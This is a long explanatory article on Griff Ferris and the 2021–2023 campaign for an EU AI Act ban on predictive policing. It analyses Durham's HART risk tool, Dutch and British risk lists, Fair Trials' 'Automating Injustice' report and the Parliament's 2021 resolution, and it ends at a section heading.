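# Griff Ferris and the campaign to ban predictive policing in the EU AI Act

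## Griff Ferris and Durham's reoffending algorithm

Griff Ferris is a British campaigner on the use of technology in policing and criminal justice. From 2021 to 2023 he was a leading figure in a campaign for a European Union ban on predictive policing. Predictive policing uses data and algorithms to forecast who may commit a crime, or where crime may happen, so that police can act beforehand.

According to CogX's *Griff Ferris*, a short profile for a technology event, Ferris started as a litigation paralegal, handled employment and benefits disputes for a legal charity, the Free Representation Unit, and volunteered for the human rights groups Liberty and Reprieve. He then became legal and policy officer at Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, where he worked on a challenge to police use of live facial recognition and a campaign to protect sexual violence victims' personal information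 during investigations. He next joined Fair Trials, an international organisation that campaigns on the right to a fair trial. When Fair Trials' *Automating Injustice* came out in September 2021, he was a legal and policy officer there and one of the report's three named contacts. By 2022 he was senior legal and policy officer, and by 2025 he was doing research for Statewatch, which monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe.

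### Forecasts about people and places

Person-based prediction produces a forecast or risk score about a named individual. In the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Sarah Brayne of the University of Texas at Austin explains that police use such data to identify likely victims as well as suspected offenders.

Place-based prediction, also called geographic crime prediction, forecasts crime in an area. Big Brother Watch's *Written evidence (NTL0037)*, a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, gives the example of PredPol, a commercial product that uses the type, place and time of past crimes. Like an earthquake model, it assumes that one offence brings "aftershocks" nearby. Kent Police used PredPol from 2013 to 2018 and then scrapped it. A superintendent said it had been hard to show that it had reduced crime.

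Both methods learn from police records, which reflect where officers looked as well as where crime took place. If police respond to a forecast by sending more officers to a person or a street, those officers will record more there, and the new records will support the old forecast, a cycle critics call a feedback loop.

Ferris and his allies hoped to change the AI Act, an EU regulation that sorts uses of artificial intelligence by risk. Article 5 bans a short list of uses, called prohibited practices. High-risk systems are legal but subject to duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Some other systems carry only disclosure duties, and most carry no new duties. Police can therefore use a forecasting tool that is classed as high-risk, subject to the high-risk duties, but not one that falls under Article 5. An EU law like this starts with a proposal from the European Commission.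 The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each decide what they want to amend. The three institutions then settle the text in a closed negotiation called the trilogue, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

Britain had left the EU by then, so the Act could not apply to the police in County Durham. The campaign still used their algorithm as one of its examples. It is useful for understanding how person-based prediction works, because its developers published so much about it.

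### How HART worked

After an arrest in England, a custody officer decides whether to release the suspect on bail, hold them, prosecute them or deal with them out of court. The standard guide to that decision is based on the present offence and doesn't predict reoffending, which Durham Constabulary also wanted to do. In mid-2016, Cambridge researchers led by the criminologists Geoffrey Barnes and Lawrence Sherman installed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) there. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* calls HART the first AI tool of its kind in the world.

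The fullest account is Sheena Urwin's master's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016). Urwin tested HART on fresh data, but she was not an outsider, since she was Durham's head of criminal justice and Barnes supervised her thesis.

Barnes built HART using data on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. For each event, he had 34 predictors describing the suspect and a record of what the suspect did over the following two years. Twenty-nine of the predictors concerned the suspect's criminal history. The rest were age, gender, the number of police intelligence reports about the suspect, and two versions of the suspect's home postcode.

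The method is called a random forest. A decision tree splits cases again and again according to their predictors until it reaches a verdict. HART contained 509 such trees. Each grew from a random subset of the cases and a random selection of predictors, so that the trees differed and did not all make the same mistakes. For a new suspect, every tree cast one vote for one of three classes:

- high risk: a serious offence within two years, such as murder, wounding, robbery, a sexual offence or a firearms offence;
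- moderate risk: an offence, but no serious one;
- low risk: no offence.

The class with the most votes became the forecast, even when the margin was small. Urwin describes one suspect whom HART put in the low class by two votes, with 198 trees voting low, 196 moderate and 115 high.

The thesis counts the forecast for that suspect among HART's worst errors, because the suspect was later arrested for arson with intent to endanger life and for grievous bodily harm. But a court found the suspect not guilty. Urwin looked closely at two more cases in which a "low" suspect turned out "high". One suspect was arrested for rape and the other for sexual offences against a child, but the authorities took no further action in either case. HART's makers thus counted arrests as reoffending, and none of these three cases ended in a conviction. HART also used only Durham's own records, so it could underestimate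 the risk from a suspect with a violent past elsewhere. Urwin conceded this weakness in the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions*.

The forecast mattered most because of a scheme called Checkpoint. Suspects who joined it agreed to a programme of support aimed at the causes of their offending, and they avoided prosecution if they completed it. Only suspects whom HART classed as moderate risk were eligible. In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), including Urwin and Barnes, insist that HART was advisory and that officers kept their discretion. But they also write that the tool's purpose was to make moderate-risk suspects eligible for Checkpoint, so the score still affected who could avoid prosecution.

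Checkpoint seems to have worked. In *Checkpoint*, Weir, Kilili and colleagues (2022) report a trial that randomly assigned 521 offenders between August 2016 and March 2018. Those in the programme reoffended less than the control group. This result supports the programme, but it is little evidence on whether an algorithm should choose who gets in. It does make a wrong "high" score more serious, since the person who received one missed out on a useful programme.

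### Erring on the side of caution

*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) explains that a classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and that one can do more harm than the other. For example, a spam filter does more harm by deleting a genuine email than by letting an advertisement through. Durham thought its worst mistake would be to rate someone low risk who then committed a serious offence. A random forest lets its builder give each kind of error a different weight, and Barnes gave this one the most, so the model tended to overestimate risk.

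Urwin tested the finished model on all 14,882 custody events from 2013 and compared its forecasts with the next two years of police records. The table gives each combination of forecast and outcome as a percentage of all events.

| HART's forecast | Serious offence followed | Lesser offence followed | No offence followed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.26 | 10.01 | 2.23 | 18.49 |
| Moderate | 4.88 | 32.53 | 13.55 | 50.95 |
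| Low | 0.73 | 5.81 | 24.02 | 30.55 |
| All | 11.86 | 48.35 | 39.79 | 100 |

HART was correct in 62.8% of cases, meaning that high-risk suspects committed a serious offence, moderate-risk suspects a lesser one, and low-risk suspects none. It overestimated the risk in about 26% of cases and underestimated it in about 11%. Of the suspects it classed as low risk, 2.4% went on to commit a serious offence, which was the error Durham feared most. This figure is the source of Barnes's statement that HART was 98% accurate at avoiding the most dangerous mistake.

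The top row shows that only 34% of "high" forecasts were right. In another 54%, the suspect went on to commit a lesser offence and so belonged in the moderate class, which Checkpoint was for. Protecting the public from a rare error therefore excluded many of the people the scheme was meant to help.

Press coverage made HART look better than this. The BBC reported in 2017 that high-risk forecasts were accurate 88% of the time. That figure fits Urwin's table only if a "high" forecast counts as correct whenever the suspect committed any offence, however minor.

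### The Experian profiles

One of HART's two postcode predictors came from a marketing product. In April 2018, Big Brother Watch's *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* revealed that Durham had fed the tool data from Mosaic, which the credit-checking company Experian uses to sort British households into 66 types. Experian compiled Mosaic from about 850 million pieces of data, including benefit claims, exam results, health data and first names linked to ethnicity. The police had paid Experian £45,913, including £25,913 for Mosaic.

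The types read like caricatures. "Asian Heritage" described extended families in cheap Victorian terraces, whose members, if employed, did routine low-paid work in transport or food service. "Crowded Kaleidoscope" described multicultural families in cramped flats, with names such as Abdi and Asha. "Low Income Workers" had few qualifications and watched a lot of television. A predictor like this can act as a proxy, standing in for ethnicity or poverty even when nobody enters either as a variable.

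Urwin replied for the force that it had bought Mosaic to understand its communities better, that the Mosaic code was one variable in the first version of HART, and that the custody sergeant still made the final decision. HART's developers had earlier told Parliament that a postcode had an effect only in combination with the other predictors. That is true of every predictor in a random forest and does not resolve the concern about proxies. The developers had also written that postcodes were unlikely to stand in for race in Durham, given its particular population, though they acknowledged that this was "currently untested".

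The developers also saw the danger of a feedback loop. They wrote that if police targeted the postcodes with the highest forecasts, more people there would come to police attention, and the resulting arrests would train later versions of the model. HART scored people who were already in custody, so this would happen only if the scores also influenced policing outside the station. Urwin thought they could. In her thesis, she named intensive police attention to the suspect as one consequence of a wrong "high" forecast.

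After a long freedom-of-information dispute, Big Brother Watch (2019) established that Durham had removed Mosaic less than three weeks after the exposé. Experian also renamed some of the types, changing "Asian Heritage" to "Large Family Living", which Big Brother Watch called cosmetic. The group's 2018 announcement quotes its director, Silkie Carlo, and neither that announcement nor the 2019 one mentions Ferris, so the credit belongs to the organisation.

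### Twelve thousand people

Ferris's published comments on HART date from 2022. Fair Trials had used freedom-of-information law to find out how often Durham had run the tool, and it published the results in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*. HART had assessed 12,200 people 22,265 times between 2016 and 2021. Fair Trials broke the assessments down into 12,262 moderate risk, 7,111 low risk and 3,292 high risk. These add up to 22,665, 400 more than the stated total, so one of the figures is probably a slip. Fair Trials also writes of 3,292 "people" at high risk, but the sum shows that these are assessments, and one person could account for several.

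Ferris complained that people may never have known that an algorithm influenced the charges against them, let alone had a chance to appeal. HART's own developers had raised the same issue in ALGO-CARE, their checklist for police algorithms, which asks how individuals learn that a tool has informed a decision about them. Ferris also asked Durham to publish how many people it had charged after a HART assessment. Fair Trials said that the force had released neither that number nor the number of people it sent to Checkpoint. Without the charging figures, nobody outside the force can tell how often the score changed what happened to a suspect.

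His claim that the system had profiled thousands of people using "racist stereotypes" was weaker. The description fits Mosaic, but HART stopped using Mosaic in the spring of 2018, and the figures continue for years after that. He also said that such data "always" builds past discrimination into decisions. The developers had not tested this for Durham, which is a fair criticism of them but does not prove his point.

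### Was HART no better than a guess?

In the same release, Fair Trials put HART's accuracy at 53.8%, "no better than a guess, or flipping a coin". The figure comes from a preliminary study by Barnes, which *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) described that January. Barnes took people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017 and followed them for two years. Custody officers also made their own forecasts for the study and were right 52.2% of the time.

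HART had three classes, so a random guess would be right a third of the time, and Fair Trials was wrong to compare the tool to a coin toss. A harder test is to compare HART with a forecast that rates everyone moderate. That forecast would have been right 48% of the time in 2013, because 48% of custody events led to a lesser offence. If the mix was similar in 2016 and 2017, HART was more accurate by five or six percentage points. Fair Trials was right that the tool added little by this measure.

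If HART's 53.8% accuracy is guesswork, so is the officers' 52.2%, and removing the algorithm would leave any forecasting to people who do slightly worse. Barnes said the figures showed "the value of human decision making", and also that the algorithm had done noticeably better. But its overall accuracy was only 1.6 points higher, and Thompson does not give the number of cases needed to judge whether that is more than chance. HART's lead was larger on two narrower measures. Its low-risk forecasts were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the officers. By Thompson's account, HART had placed 89.8% of the people who returned to custody for a serious offence in the high-risk class, and the officers 81.2%. Barnes also argued that HART was more consistent, because it applied the same rules to every suspect while each officer develops their own. Earlier figures from Oswald and colleagues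 support him at least on the difference between officers and the model, which agreed in only 55.5% of cases. Officers avoided both extremes, calling 61.4% of suspects moderate risk.

The 89.8% is puzzling because the equivalent figure for HART in 2013 was 52.7%, and such a large rise is hard to reconcile with a fall in overall accuracy. The 89.8% may include people whom HART had classified as moderate risk. If the 2013 figure included them too, it would be about 94%.

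Overall accuracy had been 62.8% in Urwin's test, which covered 2013, the year after the training data ended. Barnes's covered suspects who arrived three or four years later, so the two results don't conflict. Urwin had already noticed that violence and sexual offences made up a growing share of recorded crime in Durham, and she warned that HART might be applying outdated patterns. Barnes said in 2018 that such a tool needed to be updated often with recent data. The model's age is therefore the most likely cause of the drop, although no one involved seems to have tested this. The loss of Mosaic came too late to explain it, since HART had scored these suspects before April 2018. Checkpoint may have contributed slightly, because if the programme stopped a moderate-risk person from offending, a reasonable forecast would be counted as an error.

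Fair Trials had made a similar charge in 2021, when it called Urwin's result "little better than a guess" and said that high-risk predictions were only 52% accurate. The second claim misreads Urwin, whose 52.7% figure is the share of serious offenders whom HART had rated high risk. HART's high-risk predictions came true 34% of the time, a figure that would have made Fair Trials' case stronger.

### The end of HART

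Durham says it stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refining the model under proper ethical and legal oversight. The date appears in Thompson's article and in Walker's nearly identical *AI can predict reoffending, university study finds* (2022), which refers to the force as "we" and so evidently comes from a police press release. Fair Trials says that Durham stopped using HART in 2021. Its September 2021 report describes HART in the present tense and quotes Durham's expectation that its use would expand. The force is the better source on its own practice, and if its date is right, HART had been out of use for a year when that report appeared.

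Fair Trials pointed out the irony that police forces buy such systems to save money, yet this one had proved too expensive to maintain properly. Checkpoint continued without the algorithm. According to Durham PCC's *PCC toasts 10th anniversary of pioneering crime diversion scheme Checkpoint* (2025), the scheme was still running in June 2025, for low as well as moderate offending, and 12 other forces had adopted it.

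### The Homicide Prediction Project

Ferris returned to British risk scores in 2025, when he and Sofia Lyall did research for Statewatch on a Ministry of Justice project. Documents they obtained under freedom-of-information law describe the Homicide Prediction Project, which began in January 2023 at the request of the prime minister's office. It aimed to find out which facts in official data best predict that a person will kill. The Home Office, Greater Manchester Police and London's Metropolitan Police took part.

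Under its agreement with the ministry, the Manchester force shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses, missing people and people with safeguarding concerns as well as suspects. The ministry expected "health markers", which cover mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, to have significant predictive power. The documents also refer to the system's "future operationalisation", which suggests that officials intended more than a study. Lyall called on the ministry to stop.

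HART's record is a reason to doubt any tool for predicting homicide, apart from questions of rights. Serious offences followed 12% of Durham's custody events, and even at that rate two-thirds of HART's high-risk forecasts were wrong. Homicide is far rarer, so a model of the same quality would be wrong about a much larger share of the people it flagged.

The ministry told The Guardian that the project was for research only and used data only on people with at least one conviction. Its account is consistent with Statewatch's only if the victims and witnesses in the Manchester data also had convictions.

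## The 2021 report "Automating Injustice" and its arguments

Fair Trials published *Automating Injustice* on 9 September 2021, less than five months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The report describes 13 systems in six countries: five in the Netherlands, three in Britain (including HART), two in Germany, and one each in Italy, Spain and Ukraine. It concludes that the law should ban police and courts from using software to predict who will offend. The arguments are the organisation's rather than Ferris's own, though he later pressed them in the campaign.

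"Automating Injustice" draws on public documents, freedom-of-information requests, earlier studies and interviews with lawyers, practitioners and people affected by the systems. The researchers ran no statistical tests and chose cases partly for showing the "most harmful impact", so the cases can show that harm occurs, but not how common it is. Many of the systems are also simpler than the term AI suggests. Fair Trials includes any software that turns data into an output that influences a decision, from points scores and fixed lists of criteria to machine learning.

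### ProKid and the Amsterdam lists

Dutch police introduced ProKid in 2011 to rate the risk that a child will offend. The first version covered children under 12, and later ones covered teenagers. ProKid uses police records of the child as a suspect, victim or witness, and similar records about people at the same address. It then rates the child white for no sign of risk, or yellow, orange or red as the risk rises. A child can get a worse colour for having been the victim of a crime, or for something a parent did. The police monitor children with a rating and refer their families to youth care and child protection services. In one case, a child's rating reactivated the father's criminal record, which the police should have erased after five years, and that record then raised the child's risk rating.

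An evaluation for the Dutch justice ministry looked at 2,444 children rated yellow, orange or red and judged 1,542 of the ratings correct, or 63%. The police's own data did not support the ratings of the other 900 or so children, which involved system errors, registration errors or irrelevant incidents. The evaluators seem to have checked whether the records justified the colour, not whether the child later offended, so the 63% figure is not comparable with HART's accuracy.

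Amsterdam's Top600 is a list of about 600 people whom the police, prosecutors and care services deal with jointly. Fair Trials presents it as a forecast of who will commit "high-impact crime", such as burglary, robbery and serious violence, but the entry criteria mostly concern the past. A person needed arrests for such crimes, an appearance before a prosecutor or examining magistrate, and at least one conviction in the past five years, according to *De effectiviteit van de Top600-aanpak* (Beijersbergen, Tollenaar and colleagues, 2023), a study by the justice ministry's research centre. People who were added to the list between 2012 and 2015 had on average twelve previous criminal cases.

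Fair Trials says one criterion was an appearance before a "bankruptcy judge" and cites this as a clear attempt to link crime with poverty. "Bankruptcy judge" is apparently a mistranslation. The Dutch title *rechter-commissaris* can mean a judge who supervises bankruptcies, but here it means the magistrate who examines criminal suspects.

Prosecutors promised to punish people on the list "quickly, severely and consistently" and to ask for higher sentences. Under a policy called "Very Irritating Policing", officers acted on small infringements by people who did not cooperate. Eline Groenendaal, a lawyer, described a client whom the police arrested whenever they were looking for a street robber and usually released after a day. Arrests counted towards staying on the list, so the police attention he got for being on it helped keep him there. The programme also gave each person a coordinator who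 arranged help with matters such as housing, work and care.

In 2020 the Dutch broadcaster NPO reported that more than a third of the "Top 600 boys" were of Moroccan descent. Fair Trials treats this as a clear example of racial bias. The figure shows who bears the burden of the policy, but not whether this group is overrepresented because of the selection criteria, earlier bias in arrests and convictions, or differences in offending. Separating these causes would require data on ethnicity, which Dutch police do not record. Beijersbergen and colleagues had each person's country of birth, with Morocco as a separate category, but they published only whether people were born in the Netherlands, at the request of the municipal centre that runs the programme.

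A second list, the Top400, started in 2015 for younger people. According to criteria quoted by Fair Trials, someone suspected of a high-impact crime could be added if at least three further concerns applied, such as truancy, three changes of primary school, or involvement in domestic violence as a victim, witness or suspect. Someone could also be added on the basis of one arrest and a worrying pattern of police contacts. PILP's *Top400* (2022), a study for a Dutch litigation group that Fair Trials supported, accused the city of criminalising nuisance behaviour.

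Amsterdam's mayor, Halsema (2022), replied to the critics in a letter to the city council, *Recente media-aandacht voor de Top400-aanpak*. She wrote that entry required at least two arrests as well as three concerns, and that ethnicity, nationality and postcode played no part. She added that 88% of the young people who had joined that year were already under a court-imposed measure, and that nobody had ever joined merely as a victim or witness. Even the criteria in the 2021 report support this last point, since both routes required the police to have suspected or arrested the person.

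But Halsema disclosed that in July 2016 the city had selected 125 people with ProKid+, a version of the police algorithm. Although researchers had validated the tool, the city then abandoned it because families could not follow how it weighed the factors. That supports the critics' argument that people cannot challenge a score they do not understand.

There is little sign that the Top600 reduced crime. Beijersbergen and colleagues compared people on the list with similar offenders who had narrowly missed it or whose programme never started. Corrected for time in prison, reoffending fell in both groups, but less among those on the list. High-impact offending fell only in the comparison group. The city's own monitoring had found drops of 31% to 49%, but it had no comparison group and did not correct for prison time. The study is also seriously limited because the researchers found good matches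 for only about two-fifths of the people on the list.

Closer policing might explain the result, since officers who watch someone more closely will catch more of that person's offences. The researchers found that cases against people on the list did not move faster, but they could not check whether those people's offences were more likely to be detected. Halsema responded that the city would consider changing the programme's goals and target group.

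### What 54% precision means

West Midlands Police led a British project called the National Data Analytics Solution. One of its models was designed to forecast which people already known to the police would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife in the next 24 months. Fair Trials reports that the model reached a precision of 54% in initial testing, which means that about 54 of every 100 people it flagged would commit such an offence. Precision does not measure how many future offenders the model misses.

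This is much better than chance, because very few people commit such an offence in any two years. If one in a hundred did, a random list would be right 1% of the time. A forecast can therefore be informative and still be wrong about nearly half the people it names. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the police do next. An unnecessary offer of help would do those 46 people little harm, but surveillance or repeated searches could do them a great deal. The force said it wanted to intervene early, but admitted it had no formal way to show whether the model would improve on existing practice.

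### The argument from discrimination

Fair Trials argues first that police records are biased. In the West Midlands, officers stopped and searched Black people at 4.5 times the rate for white people in 2019/20, and only 14% of searches led to an arrest. An early model in the West Midlands project was meant to identify people who drew others into crime. It used the number of times someone had been searched as a predictor, so a person whom officers often searched without result could look more dangerous.

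The next argument is about proxies for ethnicity. The Crime Anticipation System, which Dutch police have used nationally since 2017 to forecast crime by area, originally counted "non-Western" residents with at least one foreign-born parent. The definition was odd because it classed people of Japanese or Indonesian origin as Western, but not people of Turkish origin. The police removed the indicator in 2017. As of 2021 the system still used incomes, benefits, family size and the distance to the nearest known offender, and some of these can carry much of the same information. Removing every such variable might make a system useless, as Fair Trials points out, so deleting ethnicity alone is a weak remedy.

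The last step is the feedback loop, which the report illustrates most clearly with the Sensing Project in Roermond, a Dutch town with a large shopping centre. The system used cameras to score passing cars for signs that they carried travelling pickpockets or shoplifters, and a Romanian number plate added points. When a car scored highly, the system entered its details in police records even if officers found nothing against the people inside. The entry then raised the car's score on its next visit.

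The effect of a loop like this depends on how the police use the forecast. In an invented example, two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Because of past policing, North has 60 of the 100 crimes on record and South has 40. In each round, patrols record another 100 crimes, divided between the districts in the same proportion as the patrols. The table shows North's share of all records under two patrol rules.

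| Toy example | Patrols follow each district's share of records | 80% of patrols go to the district with more records |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| After 1 round | 60% | 70% |
| After 2 rounds | 60% | 73% |
| After 10 rounds | 60% | 78% |

The original error persists under the first rule and grows towards 80% under the second. In both cases, the police can say that the new data confirmed their forecast.

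The example assumes that crimes enter the records only when a patrol finds them. If half of each round's records came instead from victims, who report equally often in both districts, the first rule would slowly bring North's share back towards the true 50%, while the second would take it to 65%. The loop should therefore be weaker for burglary and car theft, which victims often report, than for drug offences or searches, which depend on where officers go. Germany's SKALA system, another of the 13 cases, forecasts only burglary and car theft. A list like the Top600 is more exposed to the loop, because arrests depend partly on whom the police are watching.

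The best contrary evidence comes from Los Angeles, where police used an algorithm's maps on some randomly chosen days and human crime analysts' maps on others. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference between the two sets of maps in the share of arrests from each ethnic group. Two of the three authors had co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the method, but random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss. It counts against the claim that an algorithm must make policing more discriminatory than it already is. It does not show that either kind of map was fair, since the analysts also worked from police records and might have sent officers to the same neighbourhoods.

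Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino* (2021) looked at a different outcome, where PredPol's forecasts fell. Its finding is compatible with the trial's because software can concentrate patrols in poor and minority areas without changing the ethnic mix of arrests, if the police would have concentrated there anyway.

Defenders of prediction can also reply that human judgement is biased, and Fair Trials provides some of the evidence. In a 2012 study for the Amsterdam police, one officer said that the choice of whom to stop depended on the district and "someone's colour". A ban on software would not change how that officer decides. "Automating Injustice" responds that automation makes such judgements look neutral and builds them into later decisions.

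One comparison in the report suggests that machines can be more biased than people. In Spain, staff assess young offenders with a structured questionnaire called SAVRY and make the final judgement themselves. Researchers found that machine-learning models predicted reoffending more accurately, but among young people who did not reoffend, the models rated foreigners high risk almost twice as often as Spaniards. This is stronger evidence of algorithmic discrimination than the ethnic make-up of the Top600, because it compares people with the same outcome.

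More recently, Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* applied the argument about biased records to British police data, and Statewatch applied it to systems across Europe. The argument will remain hard to test in much of the EU because most member states do not collect criminal justice data by ethnicity. Fair Trials wants them to start collecting it, because without it nobody can find out whether a tool discriminates.

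### The presumption of innocence

The report's second argument is that person-based prediction conflicts with the presumption of innocence, even if the forecasts are perfectly unbiased. Under that presumption, the state must prove guilt according to law before it treats someone as guilty. Fair Trials argues that prediction reverses this order, because the authorities watch, search or arrest people, or threaten to take their children into care, for something they might do. Some of the evidence goes beyond the person's own conduct. ProKid counts the records of relatives, and the West Midlands model looked at links to people charged with serious violence, which the report calls "criminalisation by association".

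"Automating Injustice" also argues that a statistical model cannot really predict what an individual will do. A risk score indicates how often people with similar characteristics offended, not what this person will do. That is true, but experienced officers and judges also generalise from people they have seen before. The objection is strongest when a score replaces inquiry into the individual case, and weaker when it only prompts one.

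The law is less favourable to Fair Trials' argument than the report's summary suggests. Fair Trials concedes that it is "unclear" whether these systems violate the presumption of innocence in European law. The EU directive on the presumption protects suspects and accused people in criminal proceedings. The European Court of Human Rights has generally held that the presumption does not cover measures taken before a charge, and that preventive measures such as surveillance are not criminal penalties. But the report also cites a broader test from the court's case law, based on whether the authorities have "substantially affected" the suspect's situation. Someone the police stop every week might meet that test, but the report cites no judgment that applies it to a risk score.

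This concession weakens the claim that predictive policing already breaks the law, but it explains why Fair Trials wanted a new law. If human rights law protects people only once they become suspects, it will rarely apply to a system designed to act before then.

A defender of prevention would object that the state often acts on risk without declaring anyone guilty. Police patrol places where they expect trouble, and judges consider the danger of reoffending when deciding on pretrial detention. Few people would call an extra patrol a punishment. The report's argument is more persuasive where a forecast leads to coercion against a named person. Among the 13 cases, it applies strongly to a young child with a red rating and no offence. It is weaker for the Top600, since everyone on that list had a conviction, but it still applies to arrests made merely because someone was listed.

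### Who can challenge a score?

The third argument is about accountability. Fair Trials says that people can defend themselves against an automated assessment only if the authorities tell them about it, explain how it influenced the decision, give them access to the system's workings and let them challenge the result. Each condition depends on the one before; for example, a defendant who does not know a score exists cannot ask for the reasons behind it.

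Companies may treat the workings of their systems as trade secrets. The developer of Delia, a crime-prediction system that police in Milan have used, would not publish the system's accuracy and called the figure "unimportant". The report also lists HART among the systems with proprietary software, but HART is a poor example because its developers published so much about it. Some machine-learning models are also too complex for even their operators to explain.

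"Automating Injustice" argues that people tend to trust automated advice too much (automation bias), which weakens governments' usual defence that a human makes the final decision. OASys is the tool that prison and probation staff in England and Wales use to assess offenders. Lawyers there told Fair Trials that probation staff added no comment to its high scores but often listed reasons to doubt its low ones. The report gives no figures on how common this is, but if it is typical, human review mainly corrects scores that are too low.

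EU data protection law offers little protection. The General Data Protection Regulation and the directive on police data both restrict decisions with serious effects that are based "solely" on automated processing. If an officer reads the score and signs the decision, the restriction may not apply, even if the score was the main reason for it. National law can also authorise fully automated decisions if it provides safeguards. European data protection regulators say that human involvement must be meaningful, but this is hard to prove in an individual case.

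RisCanvi, which Catalonia introduced in its prisons in 2009, shows how an appeal can fail. Staff assess every prisoner on arrival and again every six months. A screening uses ten risk factors, and a high result leads to a full assessment with 43. The factors include criminal history, education, relatives' criminal records and "sexual promiscuity". The calculation also includes whether the prisoner is Spanish or foreign. The software rates the risk of outcomes such as violent reoffending as low, medium or high. A committee can override the rating if it gives written reasons, and then decides on matters such as day release.

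A prisoner may believe that a high rating is wrong and has cost them day release. Legally, however, the prison authorities made the decision and RisCanvi only advised them. Fair Trials reports that judges would therefore hold the authorities responsible, even if the rating was the main influence on the decision. The data protection rule against solely automated decisions does not apply either, because a committee was involved. A Spanish law professor quoted in the report said that the rule "has a big hole for these cases".

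### Why the report wants a ban

"Automating Injustice" proposes remedies short of a ban for many of these accountability problems in other criminal justice tools. Authorities would have to commission independent tests for bias before and during use, open the system to inspection, notify the people affected, explain in writing how the output influenced each decision, and provide a way to challenge it. However, Fair Trials argues that no safeguards would be enough for prediction, profiling and risk assessment. Notification and a right of appeal would help someone contest a wrong score, but the state would still be judging them for something they had not done.

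The case for a total ban therefore depends mostly on the presumption of innocence. If bias and secrecy were the only problems, a government could permit any tool that passed an independent test instead of banning them all. Fair Trials doubts that any tool trained on police records could pass, but the 13 cases cannot establish that because they were chosen for their harm.

The proposed ban is also very wide. It would stop police, courts and other criminal justice authorities from using any automated assessment of a person's risk of criminal behaviour, so it would end RisCanvi and the algorithmic parts of OASys as well as predictive policing. Prison authorities would still have to decide whom to release, and the report does not show that they would do so more fairly without a score. It is less clear whether the ban covers place-based prediction. Three of the case studies involve forecasting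 crime in particular areas, but the recommendation mentions only "people's risk or likelihood of 'criminal' behaviour".

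## The campaign for a ban, 2021 to 2023

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have let police keep using most of the systems described in "Automating Injustice". It classed software that assesses a person's risk of offending, or predicts offences by profiling people, as high-risk but legal. Parltrack's *Activities of Samira Rafaela*, a record of amendments by one member of the European Parliament, reproduces the reasoning that accuracy, reliability and transparency are particularly important in police work. On this view, the remedy for faulty forecasts is to build the systems well and check them.

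Fair Trials rejected that view in August 2021, a month before its report came out. In its response to the proposal, *EU Commission 'AI Act' Consultation* (2021), it argued that nothing "short of a full statutory prohibition" would work. Its main reasons, as in the report, were biased police records and the presumption of innocence. It argued that safeguards could not help when a model trained on such records mostly predicts what officers will do next. Fair Trials added that the Commission had already accepted this kind of argument for real-time biometric identification, which Article 5 restricted.

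Fair Trials' response was clearer than the report about predicting crime in particular places. Fair Trials asked the EU to ban forecasting crime in geographic areas to guide police decisions, and to ban risk scores in pre-trial detention, sentencing and probation. If the EU refused, Fair Trials wanted at least safeguards like those the report proposed for other tools.

The August 2021 demand went further than Fair Trials' earlier position. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*, an undated policy paper from 2020 or later, names Ferris and the legal director Bruno Min as its contacts. It asked mainly for regulation and would have excluded only systems that could not meet minimum standards. It accepted that predictive policing tools had "legitimate objectives", and it proposed that tools used in detention decisions should favour release. The August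 2021 demand would have made those tools illegal regardless of which outcome they favoured. Ferris stated the new position when Fair Trials launched its report: "Putting safeguards or oversight in place is not sufficient."

### Parliament's resolution of October 2021

The European Parliament's civil liberties committee had already opposed police use of AI to predict the behaviour of "individuals or groups" from their past behaviour, group membership or location, in a text dated 24 June 2021. The committee reasoned that such software finds correlations but cannot explain causes or reliably predict what one person will do. It also cited a visit to the United States in February 2020, when police in New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, told MEPs that they had phased out predictive policing because it was ineffective, had a discriminatory impact and had failed in practice. The committee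 added that a switch to community policing had reduced crime there, but gave no figures.

The text became a resolution on AI in criminal law, which the Bulgarian socialist Petar Vitanov steered. Before the vote, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) tried to replace the opposition to predictive policing with a call for "the utmost caution" and safeguards against bias. The digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and 39 other organisations, including Fair Trials, urged MEPs to reject this change and two amendments on surveillance.

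Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police* reports the EPP's case, as made by its member Tom Vandenkendelaere. He argued that organised crime, child abuse, money laundering and trafficking had moved online, and that police needed AI to pursue them there. He wanted a strong legal framework, and said it was "too easy" to argue for bans without considering what officers deal with. His examples support using AI to investigate crimes better than using it to score people who might commit them, and the debate was largely about facial recognition. But his general point that a ban removes useful tools along with harmful ones also applies to prediction.

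Parliament rejected the amendments and adopted the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to its summary. Ferris called it "a landmark result" and said MEPs had made clear that police "must no longer be allowed" to use AI that produces discriminatory outcomes. His description was stronger than the text, which was not binding and "opposes" prediction but "calls for a ban" on AI that proposes judicial decisions. The committee had also written that predictions could not be the "sole basis" for an intervention, which would still allow them to be part of the basis. Still, officials told the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) that the resolution should become Parliament's position in the coming negotiations on the AI Act.

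### The coalition statement

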